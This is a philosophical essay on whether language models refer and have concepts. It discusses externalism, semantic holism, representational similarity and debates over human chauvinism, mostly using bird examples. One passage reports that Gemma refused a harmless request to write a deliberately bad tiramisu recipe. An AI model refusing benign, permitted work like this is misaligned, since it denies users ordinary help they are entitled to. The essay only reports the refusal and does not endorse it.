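Suppose a program copies words at random from bird books. Each "curlew" it prints refers to curlews, but if the words happened to form a sentence, it would do so by accident, and the sentence as a whole would have no meaning. Suppose another program takes a sentence from a biography and replaces the name with a different one. If it prints "Plato was born in 1564", the sentence is false, so it must mean something. This program has preserved the original sentence's structure. Lederman and Mahowald think language models preserve something similar,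 because they produce intelligible text when trained on intelligible text and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

Names that a model invents are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure and describe him or her under an invented name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was plainly Robespierre. A model could also draw a bird out of keyboard characters, call it Pellow and describe its beak. No earlier text used "Pellow" for that bird, so the name can't have inherited its reference.

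The reference might instead come from the people who gave feedback, built the model, wrote the prompt or read the answer. Lederman and Mahowald find problems with all four. Models that never received feedback can probably do the task, and two teams could build the same model for different purposes. A randomly generated prompt could happen to contain the request. Relying on readers raises the problem of the frog again.

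The difficulty disappears if the model is more like a librarian and intends "Pellow" to name the bird. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them explains its behavior well enough, even if the system isn't conscious. A model with such intentions could also meet Kripke's condition for passing on a name.

"Bird" is an old word, so the library view may be enough to explain how a model can use it to refer to birds. Lederman and Mahowald assume for simplicity that only proper names refer, but a photocopied page can be about curlews just as it can be about Shakespeare. Whether models have intentions matters more for names they invent than for the word "bird".

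### Do models defer to anyone?

The woman by the estuary refers to curlews partly because she would let a birdwatcher correct her. A chatbot will also say it was wrong about a bird when a user corrects it. In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) argues that we can't look inside other people to check what they refer to, so we judge by what they do in public, including whether they draw the right distinctions, accept corrections and keep to the topic. Rhee thinks language models may have a derivative form of reference, inherited from human language, but not the human kind.

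A model can accept corrections without deferring to experts, though. If it agrees with whoever spoke last, it will adopt mistakes as readily as it gives them up. To test for deference, researchers could tell a model in one conversation that an ornithological society has reclassified a species, and in another that a stranger has. A model that defers to experts should accept the society's change but not the stranger's. A correction in conversation also usually leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so any lasting deference has to come from training or from sources the model consults.

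Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that deference can sometimes replace a speaker's own intentions, but they think such cases are rare. For example, if Sita overhears that a bat is stuck in the window and reports this without knowing which kind of bat was meant, her report means whatever the person she overheard meant. A model faces a further problem, because it learned "bat" from millions of people, some writing about animals and others about cricket. For deference to settle what the model means on a given occasion, something has to determine which of these people it is deferring to. The surrounding text is the obvious candidate, and it may be enough for a sentence about caves but not for every sentence. "Curlew" is easier, because nearly everyone who writes it means the bird.

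People may also start to defer to machines about what words mean. *Technohybridism* (2026) examines how a community's use of words changes once the output of models becomes part of it. If most people learned the names of waders from a chatbot that called godwits curlews, and birdwatchers eventually adopted that usage, "curlew" would come to refer to both birds. The chatbot's initially mistaken usage would then be correct, even though its parameters had not changed.

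### Do words refer at all?

All these accounts assume that words refer to things. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reject this assumption and hold that it is people who refer, by using words. For them, a word is more like an instruction to the mind, and what someone refers to with it depends on that person's concepts and intentions. People can communicate because their private versions of a language overlap. On this view, the history of "curlew" can't enable a model to refer to curlews, because the model lacks the mental structures that people use to refer.

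Baggio and Murphy also argue that the histories externalists rely on suit only some words. It is hard to say what object the history of "democracy" would lead back to, and a language model has no obvious location for its "here" to refer to. "Bird" is a better case for the externalist because its history leads back to actual animals. But Baggio and Murphy think it is hard to state exactly what even words like "bird" cover.

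But Baggio and Murphy still want to judge whether what a model writes is true. They suggest saying that its text is *about* electrons if the same text from a person would be about electrons, even though the model can't refer to them. This makes their disagreement with externalists smaller than it first appears. If a model writes that penguins can fly, both sides can treat this as a false sentence about penguins, but they disagree about whether the model has referred to penguins.

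### How odd can a conception be?

Burge also discussed someone who believes that sofas are religious objects, and most social externalists would say that even this person has the concept of a sofa. Others think a conception can be too mistaken for someone to have the concept. Suppose a man hears that the curlews come in at dawn and concludes that curlews are fishing boats. We could say he has a wildly false belief about curlews, or that he hasn't yet acquired the concept. His willingness to be corrected supports the first description, but he might also say, "I didn't know what the word meant," which supports the second.

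A current language model is in a much better position than this man. It can classify curlews as waders and describe what they eat and how they differ from godwits. If its conception is too far from ours, that must be because it has no experience at all, not because it has the wrong kind of thing in mind. Social externalists have good reason not to treat experience as decisive for "curlew", because they accept that people can refer to viruses and long-extinct animals they have never experienced.

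Their view also helps with a problem for the idea that a model's word has partial meaning, which is that a word can't half refer to birds. The model's word can refer to all birds while the model's conception of them has only some of what a person's has.

Referring to something in this way doesn't require much understanding, however. The woman by the estuary could refer to curlews after hearing one sentence about them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some nontrivial sense. Showing that such a model's words refer wouldn't settle their disagreement. If a model writes that curlews nest in trees, social externalism can explain why this is a mistake about curlews, which nest on the ground. We would have to ask it more questions to find out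 whether it has confused them with another bird or has hardly any idea of what nesting involves.

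## Can thinkers with different experience understand each other?

If we suspect that a model has little idea of what nesting involves, we can ask it, but it will answer with more words, such as "twig" and "egg", and we can have the same doubt about those. So it matters whether two thinkers with very different experience can understand each other by talking. One well-known theory of meaning seems to imply that no one fully understands anyone else.

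### No two people mean the same

Rapaport holds that a word's meaning is its whole place in the thinker's network. This is a form of semantic holism, the view that a concept's meaning depends on all of the thinker's other concepts and beliefs. If holism is true, the ornithologist and the child mean different things by "bird", and what the child means by it changes when she learns that birds are related to crocodiles.

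In 1991, the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore called the consequences of holism outlandish. If holism is true, they wrote, no two people ever share a belief, no sentence translates another, and nobody can change their mind. Suppose a child used to say that bats are birds and now denies it. On this view, she hasn't reversed her opinion, because "bird" no longer means what it did when she said it before. Her brother doesn't contradict her when he insists that bats are birds, because he gives the word yet another meaning.

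In *What Did You Mean by That?* (2003), Rapaport accepts that no two people mean the same thing by their words but denies that this is a problem. He quotes Bertrand Russell, who said in 1918 that it would be "absolutely fatal" if people meant the same things by their words. Russell thought that what a word means to someone depends on what that person is acquainted with. People who have walked along Piccadilly attach a meaning to the name that someone who has never been to London could not. Yet a Londoner abroad can talk about Piccadilly, and the listeners will at least know it as an important street. If a word had to mean the same to everyone, travelers could never tell people at home what they had seen.

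By the same reasoning, someone back from Antarctica can describe penguins to friends who have never smelled a colony. But Russell's listeners, who hadn't seen Piccadilly, had walked along other streets, and he doesn't explain how much a speaker and a listener must have in common.

### Comparing distances

The philosopher Paul Churchland held that similar meanings are enough for thinkers to understand each other. He treated the possible states of a neural network as a space in which similar things lie close together. The Blog of the APA's *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (2026) describes this space as a map of similarities and differences, with concepts as its dense regions. Two thinkers would have similar concepts of a bird if birds had similar positions on their maps.

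Fodor and Lepore asked how anyone could compare the positions. Two networks may have different numbers of units, and the units may respond to different things. It seems we would first have to know which dimensions of the two maps mean the same thing, but Churchland hoped to do without sameness of meaning.

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, proposed ignoring the dimensions and comparing only the distances between items. Neuroscientists do much the same when they compare brain activity with computer models, using a method that Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) named representational similarity analysis.

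Suppose that one system has a camera and scores things for feathers and size. Another has only text, and scores words by how often they occur with "nest", "cave" and "ticket". The numbers here are invented:

| | Camera (feathers, size) | Text (nest, cave, ticket) |
|---|---|---|
| robin | (4, 0) | (3, 0, 0) |
| penguin | (4, 3) | (2, 0, 1) |
| bat | (0, 0) | (0, 3, 0) |
| aeroplane | (0, 8) | (0, 0, 5) |

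The systems have no feature in common. To find the distance between two items in one system, square the difference on each feature, add up the squares and take the square root. For the robin and the bat, this gives $\sqrt{4^2+0^2}=4$ in the camera system and $\sqrt{3^2+3^2+0^2}\approx 4.24$ in the text system. These are all six distances:

| Pair | Camera | Text |
|---|---|---|
| robin, penguin | 3.00 | 1.41 |
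| robin, bat | 4.00 | 4.24 |
| robin, aeroplane | 8.94 | 5.83 |
| penguin, bat | 5.00 | 3.74 |
| penguin, aeroplane | 6.40 | 4.47 |
| bat, aeroplane | 8.00 | 5.83 |

Writing $a$ for the camera distances, $b$ for the text distances, and $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ for their averages (5.89 and 4.26), the correlation is

$$r=\frac{\sum (a-\bar a)(b-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum (a-\bar a)^2\,\sum (b-\bar b)^2}}=\frac{16.94}{\sqrt{26.76\times 13.35}}\approx 0.90.$$

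With only six distances, a high correlation could be luck. One way to check is to mix up the names in the text system. Swapping the robin and the penguin lowers the correlation to 0.74, and swapping the robin and the aeroplane lowers it to 0.01. Of the 24 ways to assign the four names, the correct one gives the highest correlation. So someone who knew that both systems covered the same four things could work out from the distances alone which point in the text system was the robin.

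Laakso and Cottrell tested their method on small networks that sorted 627 color samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They presented the samples in four different codes, which they likened to the senses of different species. Three codes represented the light from each sample at twelve wavelengths, using decimals, strings of zeros and ones, or bumps of activity. The fourth was the sample's number in the list. For each code, Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks from different random starting points. They then compared the networks by the activity of the units between the input and output layers.

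Maps from networks that received the same code correlated above 0.87. Maps from networks given different light codes still correlated above 0.8, although the code of zeros and ones had correlated at only about 0.6 with the other two before any learning. Maps from networks given the list numbers were somewhat less similar to the rest. So networks with different senses can still learn similar maps.

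The shared labels probably explain much of this similarity, though. Every network had to separate the reds from the blues, whatever form its input took. The list numbers contained no measurements of light, but the list was in color order, so a number was a good clue to the label. A network could therefore form a fairly similar map of the colors without receiving anything like color. This lends some support to the idea that a text-only model could map birds as people do, but it is also a reason not to treat a matching map as evidence of matching experience.

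### Do models trained on different data converge?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the much bolder argument that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their paper, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, takes its name from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of things. Pictures and text are like two sets of shadows, and a good enough learner could work back from either to the world that produced both.

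Their mathematical argument is about networks that learn which observations occur together. Under certain assumptions, the ideal network gives two items $a$ and $b$ vectors whose dot product is

$$f(a)\cdot f(b)=\log\frac{P(a\mid b)}{P(a)}+c,$$

where $c$ is a constant. The fraction measures how much more often $a$ turns up near $b$ than it does in general. If gulls turn up with boats eight times as often as chance in photographs, and eight times as often in text, both networks will learn the same similarity between gulls and boats.

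This is exactly true only if pictures and text each record every event without losing information. Writers rarely mention that a crow is black, and Huh and colleagues point out that no photograph can express a belief in the freedom of speech. They accept that two systems can agree only as far as their inputs contain the same information. In one of their tests, more detailed captions brought language models closer to vision models.

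They also compared 78 vision models and found that the more capable ones represented pictures in more similar ways. To compare language models with vision models, they took captioned pictures from Wikipedia and checked how closely each picture's nearest neighbors among the pictures matched its caption's nearest neighbors among the captions. (In the example with the robin, the camera and text systems give every item except the bat the same nearest neighbor.) Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1.

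With ten neighbors per item, a score of 0.16 means that, on average, fewer than two of the ten match. But unrelated systems would score far lower. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives the score expected by chance as $k/(n-1)$ for $k$ neighbors among $n$ items. For ten neighbors among the 1,024 pairs in the paper's own version of the test, that is about 0.01.

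Scores on other measures are much easier to inflate. Gröger and colleagues show that measures of overall geometry rise when a network's vectors have many entries compared with the number of test items, even if the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to match by luck. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled pairs produced. This is the same idea as mixing up the names of the robin and the aeroplane.

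Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models. It lowered the correlation between CKA, a standard measure of overall geometry, and the quality of the language model from 0.86 to 0.45. For the overlap of neighbors, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that as models improve, they become more alike in which items are neighbors but not in how far apart the items are. This is a difficulty for Laakso and Cottrell's proposal that points in two systems represent the same thing if they have the same distances to other points. Two models could both place the tern nearest to the gull and still fail that test because the distances differ.

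In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) regard the question of overall convergence as still open, because they show that correcting the best match across layers can itself make that convergence disappear. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, and found that untrained models with random weights scored higher on CKA, a measure of similarity, than trained ones (0.864 versus 0.612). Much of the similarity must therefore come from the models' shared design. The trained models were alike mainly in how they represented their inputs, and this similarity didn't extend to their reasoning. Two models could therefore represent birds in much the same way and still draw different conclusions about them.

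On the other side, Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, see growing evidence of a shared geometry across text, vision, audio and neural signals. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to. Most of the research is about pictures and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that convergence is largely unexplored in systems that learn how the world changes when they act. So there is little evidence about any part of a concept that comes from acting, such as what a child learns about pigeons by chasing them.

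### Similar maps of different things

Churchland welcomed Laakso and Cottrell's method in 1998 as a decisive answer to his critics. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that it answered a different question, because its dimensions are units in a network and they had asked about dimensions that are properties, such as being heavy or having feathers. Two networks may have similar patterns of activity that are about different things.

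The word "robin" is a real example of this. In England it refers to a small bird with an orange face and breast. In America it refers to a thrush nearly twice as long, which settlers named after the bird they knew from home. Both are familiar garden birds that have reddish breasts and eat worms, so the word occupies similar places in an English gardener's network and an American gardener's, even though it refers to different species.

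Fodor and Lepore also imagine two people who place rocks identically on the dimensions of hardness, color and weight. One of them also has a dimension for how animate things are, and considers rocks more animate than turtles. Their maps match on every dimension they share, but it is hard to say that they have similar concepts of a rock. Laakso and Cottrell's method would detect this difference, because the extra dimension changes the distances. But a correlation cannot show whether the two concepts are similar enough, or why a disagreement about animacy should matter more than one about color.

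Fodor and Lepore argue that even a good measure of similarity wouldn't give us a theory of meaning. Such a theory should specify when a sentence is true. Being in a coma on your deathbed is similar to being dead, but if "dead" covered both, "Nixon is dead" could have been true while Nixon was still alive. Bats resemble birds in several ways, but it isn't even roughly true that bats are birds. A theory of meaning should also help explain what people do, such as why someone who wants a diamond may refuse a very similar fake.

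The dimensions also need meanings. If a dimension is about feathers because feathers change its value, Fodor and Lepore ask, why shouldn't the concept "bird" be about birds because birds cause it to occur? We would then not need the concept's position on the map to explain its meaning. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related objection to the convergence hypothesis, arguing that without an account of what fixes a representation's content, researchers may mistake a spurious correlation for genuine representation.

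These objections are strong against the idea that similarity determines what a word refers to. They are much weaker if something else fixes reference, such as the language community or the system's training. The child and her brother can then disagree about bats, because both are talking about birds. The similarity of their maps can still help explain how easily they understand each other. On this view, the outlandish consequences apply only to conceptions, which differ from person to person and change as people learn.

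### Finding and repairing misunderstandings

Rapaport thinks that speakers can compare a word only with their own internal representations of the world, never with the world itself, so he doesn't appeal to shared reference. On his view, we almost never understand each other exactly, but we almost always come close. We can ignore the small misunderstandings and repair the larger ones through what he calls negotiation. A listener forms a hypothesis about what the speaker meant, tests it (usually by asking a question) and revises her beliefs based on the result.

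Suppose an American tells an English gardener about a robin ten inches long. The gardener assumes he means the bird she knows, but the size is wrong, so she asks, "By 'robin', do you mean the little one with the orange face?" He says no and describes a thrush. She now has two concepts for the word "robin", and neither person needed direct access to the other's mind.

Rapaport discusses an example from the psychologist Jerome Bruner, in which a physicist warns her small child about getting a shock from electricity. The child may hardly know what electricity is, but the two can keep talking, and the child's concept can gradually become more like the mother's. Bruner says they have a joint referent, while Rapaport thinks they have only the word in common. The mother can't compare her concept with the child's directly, so she compares it with her own idea of what the child thinks.

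People negotiate what they mean only when something sounds wrong. The mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn once overheard some chemists puzzling over a molecular structure and thought they were discussing mathematical lattices. He told them the solution in terms of lattices, and they understood it in terms of chemistry. Rapaport admits he can't rule out such unnoticed differences, but considers them harmless as long as they have no practical consequences.

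A chatbot can keep almost any conversation going, so a conversation in which nothing sounds wrong is poor evidence that it has understood. A better test is a task in which a misunderstanding could have consequences, such as asking a system with a camera to find the robin in the garden. A text-only model can at least form a hypothesis about what someone means, check it with questions and change its answers.

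### From pregnancy to the Black Cloud

Negotiation might fail if the two thinkers were too different. Rapaport calls this Winston's Problem, after Patrick Winston, whose textbook contains ZOOKEEPER. In the 1970s Winston wrote programs that described scenes using human notions such as "left of" and "on top of", partly because a machine with other notions would be hard for people to teach. Rapaport distinguishes seven grades of the problem:

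| Grade | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Experience | A man uses the word "pregnant" |
| 2 | Public language | Two speakers need a translation |
| 3 | Basic beliefs about the world | Western doctors see viruses where the Kulina of Brazil see *dori*, a substance that a shaman injects into a victim |
| 4 | Details of the internal code | Two programs built on SNePS label their links differently |
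| 5 | The internal code, within one general type | SNePS and another symbolic system, KL-ONE |
| 6 | The type of internal code | A symbolic program and a neural network |
| 7 | Body, internal code, beliefs and public language | A human and the Black Cloud |

The Black Cloud is an intelligent cloud in a 1957 novel by Fred Hoyle. Rapaport suggests that it might have no concept of "in", because it has no inside. It might say that a pea in a cup is *on* the cup. If the pea were in a closed box, the Cloud might notice only that the box rattled when shaken and that, once opened, the box had a pea on it.

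A language model's "bird" doesn't fit any single row. Like the man who talks about pregnancy, a text-only model uses a word for something it hasn't experienced. Rapaport says that others understand the man when he uses "pregnant", and that he understands women's use of it within recognized limits. But he has a body and has presumably felt tired, sick and heavy, so he has some experience from which to imagine pregnancy. A text-only model has no experience of any animal from which to imagine a bird, so in this respect it is closer to the Cloud.

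The model's public language, however, is as close to ours as anyone's could be. It learned English from people who have insides, and it writes that the wren is *in* the hedge. Rapaport's scale assumes that a thinker with a very alien body will also lack our language, which was reasonable in 2003. But he also thinks that speakers can overcome the problem if they share a language and are able and willing to negotiate in it. By that standard, a model's "bird" is much closer to the man's "pregnant" than to anything the Cloud might say. The recognized limits would be wider, and would include things like how a hen feels in your hands.

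Ludwig Wittgenstein was less hopeful. "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him," he wrote. On a common reading, he meant that words get their meaning from the activities they are part of, and that a lion's life is too unlike ours. If so, a common language isn't enough for understanding, and Rapaport's optimism doesn't resolve the problem. But a lion shares some of our activities involving birds, since it can see, chase and eat an ostrich. If a lion told us that there was an ostrich behind a bush, we would probably understand it well enough to know where to look. We might not understand its explanation of why this ostrich was worth chasing and the last one wasn't.

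A text-only model is in nearly the opposite position. It can explain why people keep hens, ring swans and feed ducks, but it does none of these things. Wittgenstein's remark gives us reason to expect trouble wherever understanding a word depends on having done something. It doesn't follow that we would understand nothing, because people can understand each other on some points in a conversation and not on others.

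### New words for machine concepts

Negotiating in English may not be enough if a machine has concepts that English has no words for. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that human and machine concepts differ. They argue that the gap won't close by itself as models grow, because machines that outperform people are likely to have concepts that people lack. Their best example is AlphaZero, a program that plays chess at a superhuman level. Researchers found concepts in it that were new to human players and taught them to four top grandmasters.

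Hewitt and colleagues recommend coining words for such concepts. A familiar label makes researchers more likely to assume that the machine's concept matches their own. For example, the network that sorted waterbirds from landbirds seems to have included the water in its class "waterbird". If that class had been given a new name, people would have had less reason to expect it to cover a mallard in a wood.

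They also tried giving new words to a Gemma model. They added a token to its vocabulary and adjusted only that token's vector until requests containing it produced the responses they wanted. One such word was meant to make responses more varied. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7, so 100 guesses had only about a 20 percent chance of including a number picked at random, compared with 69 percent for ten random guesses. With the new word in the request, Gemma's guesses became much more varied.

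Hewitt and colleagues trained another word for Gemma's own idea of a good response, using pairs of responses that Gemma had rated high and low. When they asked for responses that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not" good ones. The difference is small, but when asked for an extremely not good tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused, and refusals were often the responses it rated lowest.

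The new word came without a definition, so people had to learn its meaning by using it and seeing what happened, which is much like negotiation. Researchers could do the same with a word for whatever a vision model treats as a bird, and check whether it covers bats, aeroplanes or empty ponds. People may not be able to learn every such word. Hewitt and colleagues think a new word works best for a concept just beyond what the learner already understands, which is why it made sense to teach AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters.

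## Is it human chauvinism to say the machine has no concept?

Coining a word for a machine's concept makes sense only if the machine has concepts. Some people deny that any machine does, and others accuse them of prejudice. It is easy to list human features that a language model lacks, such as eyes, a childhood and neurons, but much harder to show that a thinker needs them to have a concept of a bird.

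### Block's two mistakes

In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), the philosopher Ned Block described two opposite ways a theory of mind can go wrong. A theory is chauvinist if it denies mental states to things that have them, and liberal if it grants mental states to things that lack them.

Block imagines that we meet Martians, trade with them, watch their films and read their scientific journals. Then psychologists discover that Martian minds work very differently from ours, perhaps storing far more and computing far less. Block thinks it would usually be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians don't think or enjoy our films. Similarly, a Martian who had talked sensibly about curlews for years wouldn't lose the concept of a curlew when we found out how its memory worked.

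It is hard for a theory of mind to include every creature that thinks without also including things that don't. Functionalism defines a mental state by what causes it and what it causes, including other mental states. Thinking that there is a bird overhead, for example, might be the state that passing birds tend to cause and that makes people look up. But a functionalist has to specify which causes and effects count. If they must be light falling on eyes and movements of limbs, the theory excludes an intelligent creature that communicates by magnetic fields. If any inputs and outputs will do, the theory counts far too many things as having minds. Block imagines a rich eccentric who rearranges Bolivia's economy until its credits and debits have the same pattern of causes and effects as a person's mental states. Block takes it as certain that the economy still wouldn't have a mind.

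Block doubts that any physical description of inputs and outputs avoids both mistakes, though he doesn't claim to have proved it. He also argues that if our only reason to think something has a mind is that someone built it to function as we do, differences inside it are reasons for doubt. This applies to language models, because training makes them continue text as people would, so we should expect a model to produce sensible sentences about birds whether or not it has the concept. But the argument justifies only doubt, and it is weaker if we have other evidence that the model has the concept, such as a state in the model that represents birds and affects its answers in many tasks.

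On Block's definition, a theory that denies the machine a concept is chauvinist only if the machine actually has that concept. To prove that a skeptic's view is chauvinist, we would therefore first have to show that the machine has the concept. We can, however, ask whether the skeptic's reasons would also count against people having it.

### Unfair comparisons

Researchers who study animals have learned to distrust their own standards. For example, a standard that credits mental maps only to animals that navigate by sight would exclude bats and dolphins, which might make maps by echolocation. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, argues that AI researchers need the same distrust. Buckner uses "anthropofabulation" to mean judging others by human standards while exaggerating how well humans do. This can hide unfair test conditions, as in some experiments where children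 sat on a caregiver's lap while chimpanzees faced a stranger through Plexiglas.

Critics often complain that neural networks need millions of examples, while a child can learn from one. Buckner replies that they undercount the child's examples. Human vision takes in about ten to twelve images a second, so ten minutes with a new toy could provide around 7,000 views. The brain also replays experiences during sleep, which Buckner estimates could bring the total to tens of thousands. But his argument covers vision and games, not language, and a model that learns from billions of words still gets far more language than any child.

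Buckner also distrusts demands for "real" or "genuine" learning, because critics can make them stricter whenever a machine succeeds. Some critics have required a learner to use formal definitions to justify what it has learned, a standard that would mean children don't really learn to walk. It would be just as unreasonable to require a machine never to waver over what counts as a bird, since McCloskey and Glucksberg's students often changed their minds about borderline cases.

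Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe two further biases. The first, "auxiliary oversight", is to assume that a model that fails a test must lack the ability being tested. A nervous student can fail an exam on material she knows, and language models have their own equivalents of nerves:

- *Extra demands in the task.* Researchers asked models which was the better sentence, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". The models often did better when the researchers instead compared the probabilities they gave to the two sentences.
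- *Too little computation.* One model had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was "too big". It preferred "jars" at first, but switched to "glow sticks" when it could run more internal steps.
- *Interference.* A network can learn a general method of addition and still get sums wrong because answers it memorized earlier get in the way.

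GPT-4o-mini's ratings of sensory words were poor but improved greatly after it was trained on other words, so some of the poor ratings were probably failures of the first kind. But this doesn't excuse every failure. Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as auxiliary only if it is independent of the ability in question and makes performance worse. If a model knows that florbs are birds but can't work out that they probably hatch from eggs, its failure has much more to do with the ability we wanted to test.

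The second bias, "mechanistic chauvinism", is to dismiss a successful method because people don't use it. A model might add numbers by an unfamiliar method that works for any sum, and Millière and Rathkopf would count this as real competence. A table of memorized sums wouldn't qualify, because it would fail on any sum it didn't contain. So a critic can fairly object that a model has only memorized sentences about robins and penguins, but can't object merely because it represents birds in an unfamiliar way.

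Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to start from human abilities, since these are the clearest examples we have, but they object to turning every detail of the human case into a requirement.

### The Game of Lacks

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend a much bolder claim, that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They call the usual kind of argument against this view the Game of Lacks. For birds, it might go:

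1. To understand "bird", a thinker needs sense organs.
2. A language model has no sense organs.
3. So it doesn't understand "bird".

Cappelen and Dever would consider rejecting either premise. Perhaps sense organs aren't necessary. Or perhaps the model has an unfamiliar kind of perception, through a chain that runs from birds to the people who saw them, to what those people wrote, to the model.

Cappelen and Dever also reverse such arguments. Suppose a murder suspect has signed a confession, and someone objects that the victim was shot and the suspect doesn't own a gun. If the only evidence that the suspect has no gun is that most people nearby don't own one, we should conclude that the suspect probably does. Similarly, they think ChatGPT obviously answers questions, so if answering requires understanding, they conclude that it understands.

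As they acknowledge, this move works only if the starting point is better supported than the objection. Their main support is that hundreds of millions of people have used ChatGPT and take it to understand them. But training rewards a model for text that reads as if someone with understanding wrote it. Users would probably get this impression even if the model understood nothing, so the number of users who share it adds little support. We can agree that the model gave a correct answer about wrens and still disagree about whether it understood the question.

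Their "Anti-Discrimination Response" is more persuasive. Before we deny that a model has a mind because it lacks something, we should check whether some people lack it too. People differ enormously in their senses, abilities and interest in other people, but can still think and talk. This is enough to refute the claim that nobody can have a concept of a bird without seeing one.

However, it tests one missing feature at a time. A blind person can hear and touch birds, and a deaf person can see them. A text-only model has no senses at all. No human example shows that a thinker who lacked every sense from the start could have the concept. So a critic can stop requiring sight and still require some sensory contact with the world. That requirement may or may not be right, but it doesn't discriminate against blind people.

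### The case for a demanding standard

Suppose you are deciding whether to hang a bird feeder outside your bedroom window. You picture finches on it, imagine the noise at five in the morning, remember the neighbor's cat, and feel less keen. Shea (2024), in *Concepts at the Interface*, argues that concepts make this kind of thinking possible. Your concept "bird" is a label you can hold in mind and combine with almost any other. It also gives you access to information in the specialized systems you use for seeing, moving and feeling. Shea calls a concept a "plug-and-play device" because it connects these systems to general reasoning.

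Specialized systems contain rich information but can represent only certain kinds of things. Reasoning with labels is much more flexible, but the labels alone carry little detail. Connecting the two lets people think about things they have never encountered. For example, when Shea asks readers to imagine a skiing crab in a graduation gown, they can work out what it is doing with its claws.

In *Distinctively Human*, Fisher uses this account to argue that language models don't have concepts. ChatGPT gives sensible advice about planting lavender by the front door, but it can't see, smell or pick lavender, so it can't simulate doing so. Fisher adds that models seem to have no long-term memory for facts about lavender and just produce probable text that happens to express them.

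The point about memory is weak. A model that reliably answers differently worded questions about what herons eat must have stored something about herons in its parameters, even if not as separate sentences. The point about simulation is stronger for a text-only model, but it doesn't settle whether the model has concepts. Replying to Fisher in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea suggests that a model that has learned from text how colors resemble one another might run a kind of color simulation. Shea also thinks developers may add some of the missing capacities to future systems.

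Shea doesn't insist that a thinker must have these connections to have concepts. "Concept" is a theoretical term, which we can define narrowly or richly. A narrow definition might require only the ability to combine representations freely. A rich one could also require working memory, control of attention, monitoring of one's own thinking, and a place where information from different systems comes together. This hybrid way of thinking helps people find relevant information without searching through everything they know. Shea argues that current chatbots lack it and that the difference is deep, whichever definition we choose.

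Other evidence suggests that the requirement shouldn't be too strict. In an encyclopedia entry on concepts, Shea describes patients who have lost motor abilities that people normally draw on when they think about a hammer. They can still name a hammer in a picture and say what people use it for. So a concept that normally connects with movement may survive the loss of part of that connection. But these patients had presumably acquired the concept in the ordinary way, so their cases don't show that a system could acquire it without any such connections.

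In *Word Meaning in Minds and Machines* (2023), the psychologists Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy base a demanding standard for understanding words on what people do with them. They argue that a speaker's knowledge of word meanings should let her describe what is in front of her, choose words that express her goals and beliefs, follow instructions, understand new combinations of words, and change her beliefs because of what she hears. Someone who understands "bird" can point out a bird, ask for help catching one, and fetch the bird book when told to. She can also make sense of "bird umbrella", and she stops looking for the canary when she hears that it has flown away.

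None of these abilities requires a human body, so a machine could in principle have them all. Lake and Murphy found that language models of the time were fairly good at judging how similar words are but much worse in other respects. Current systems do better, because they can describe photographs, follow long instructions and handle new combinations of words. It is less clear whether they choose words to express their own goals and beliefs.

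The abstract of a 2026 talk, *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?*, gives a different reason for doubt. It suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any naturally intelligent system, and that these patterns may reveal something essential to having concepts that earlier research overlooked. But we would expect unusual patterns from any alien mind, including one with concepts. Block allows that his Martians might behave differently from us in subtle experiments. Odd failures are better evidence against a concept if they show that the system's knowledge is inconsistent. If a model wrote that ostriches are birds and that all birds hatch from eggs, but kept describing ostriches as born live, we would have reason to doubt that one concept guided all these answers.

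### Too much credit for fluent text

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, worry about the opposite mistake. They coined "Epistemia" for when plausible language replaces checking whether something is true. Search engines used to give people several documents to compare, but a chatbot gives them a single confident answer, so they can feel they know something without having judged it for themselves. For example, someone who asks whether bread is safe for ducks may accept a fluent reply without wondering how the system could know.

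This is a good reason for users to be careful, but Quattrociocchi and colleagues also claim that language models only continue patterns of text and don't represent the world. They base this partly on the fact that a model begins by cutting text into tokens, so it might split "therapist" into "the" and "rapist". Neither this nor Hattiangadi and Schoubye's point about how models store "bat" shows what the later layers represent. Cappelen and Dever call a related mistake the "Just an X" fallacy, which here would mean concluding that because a model predicts tokens, it does nothing else.

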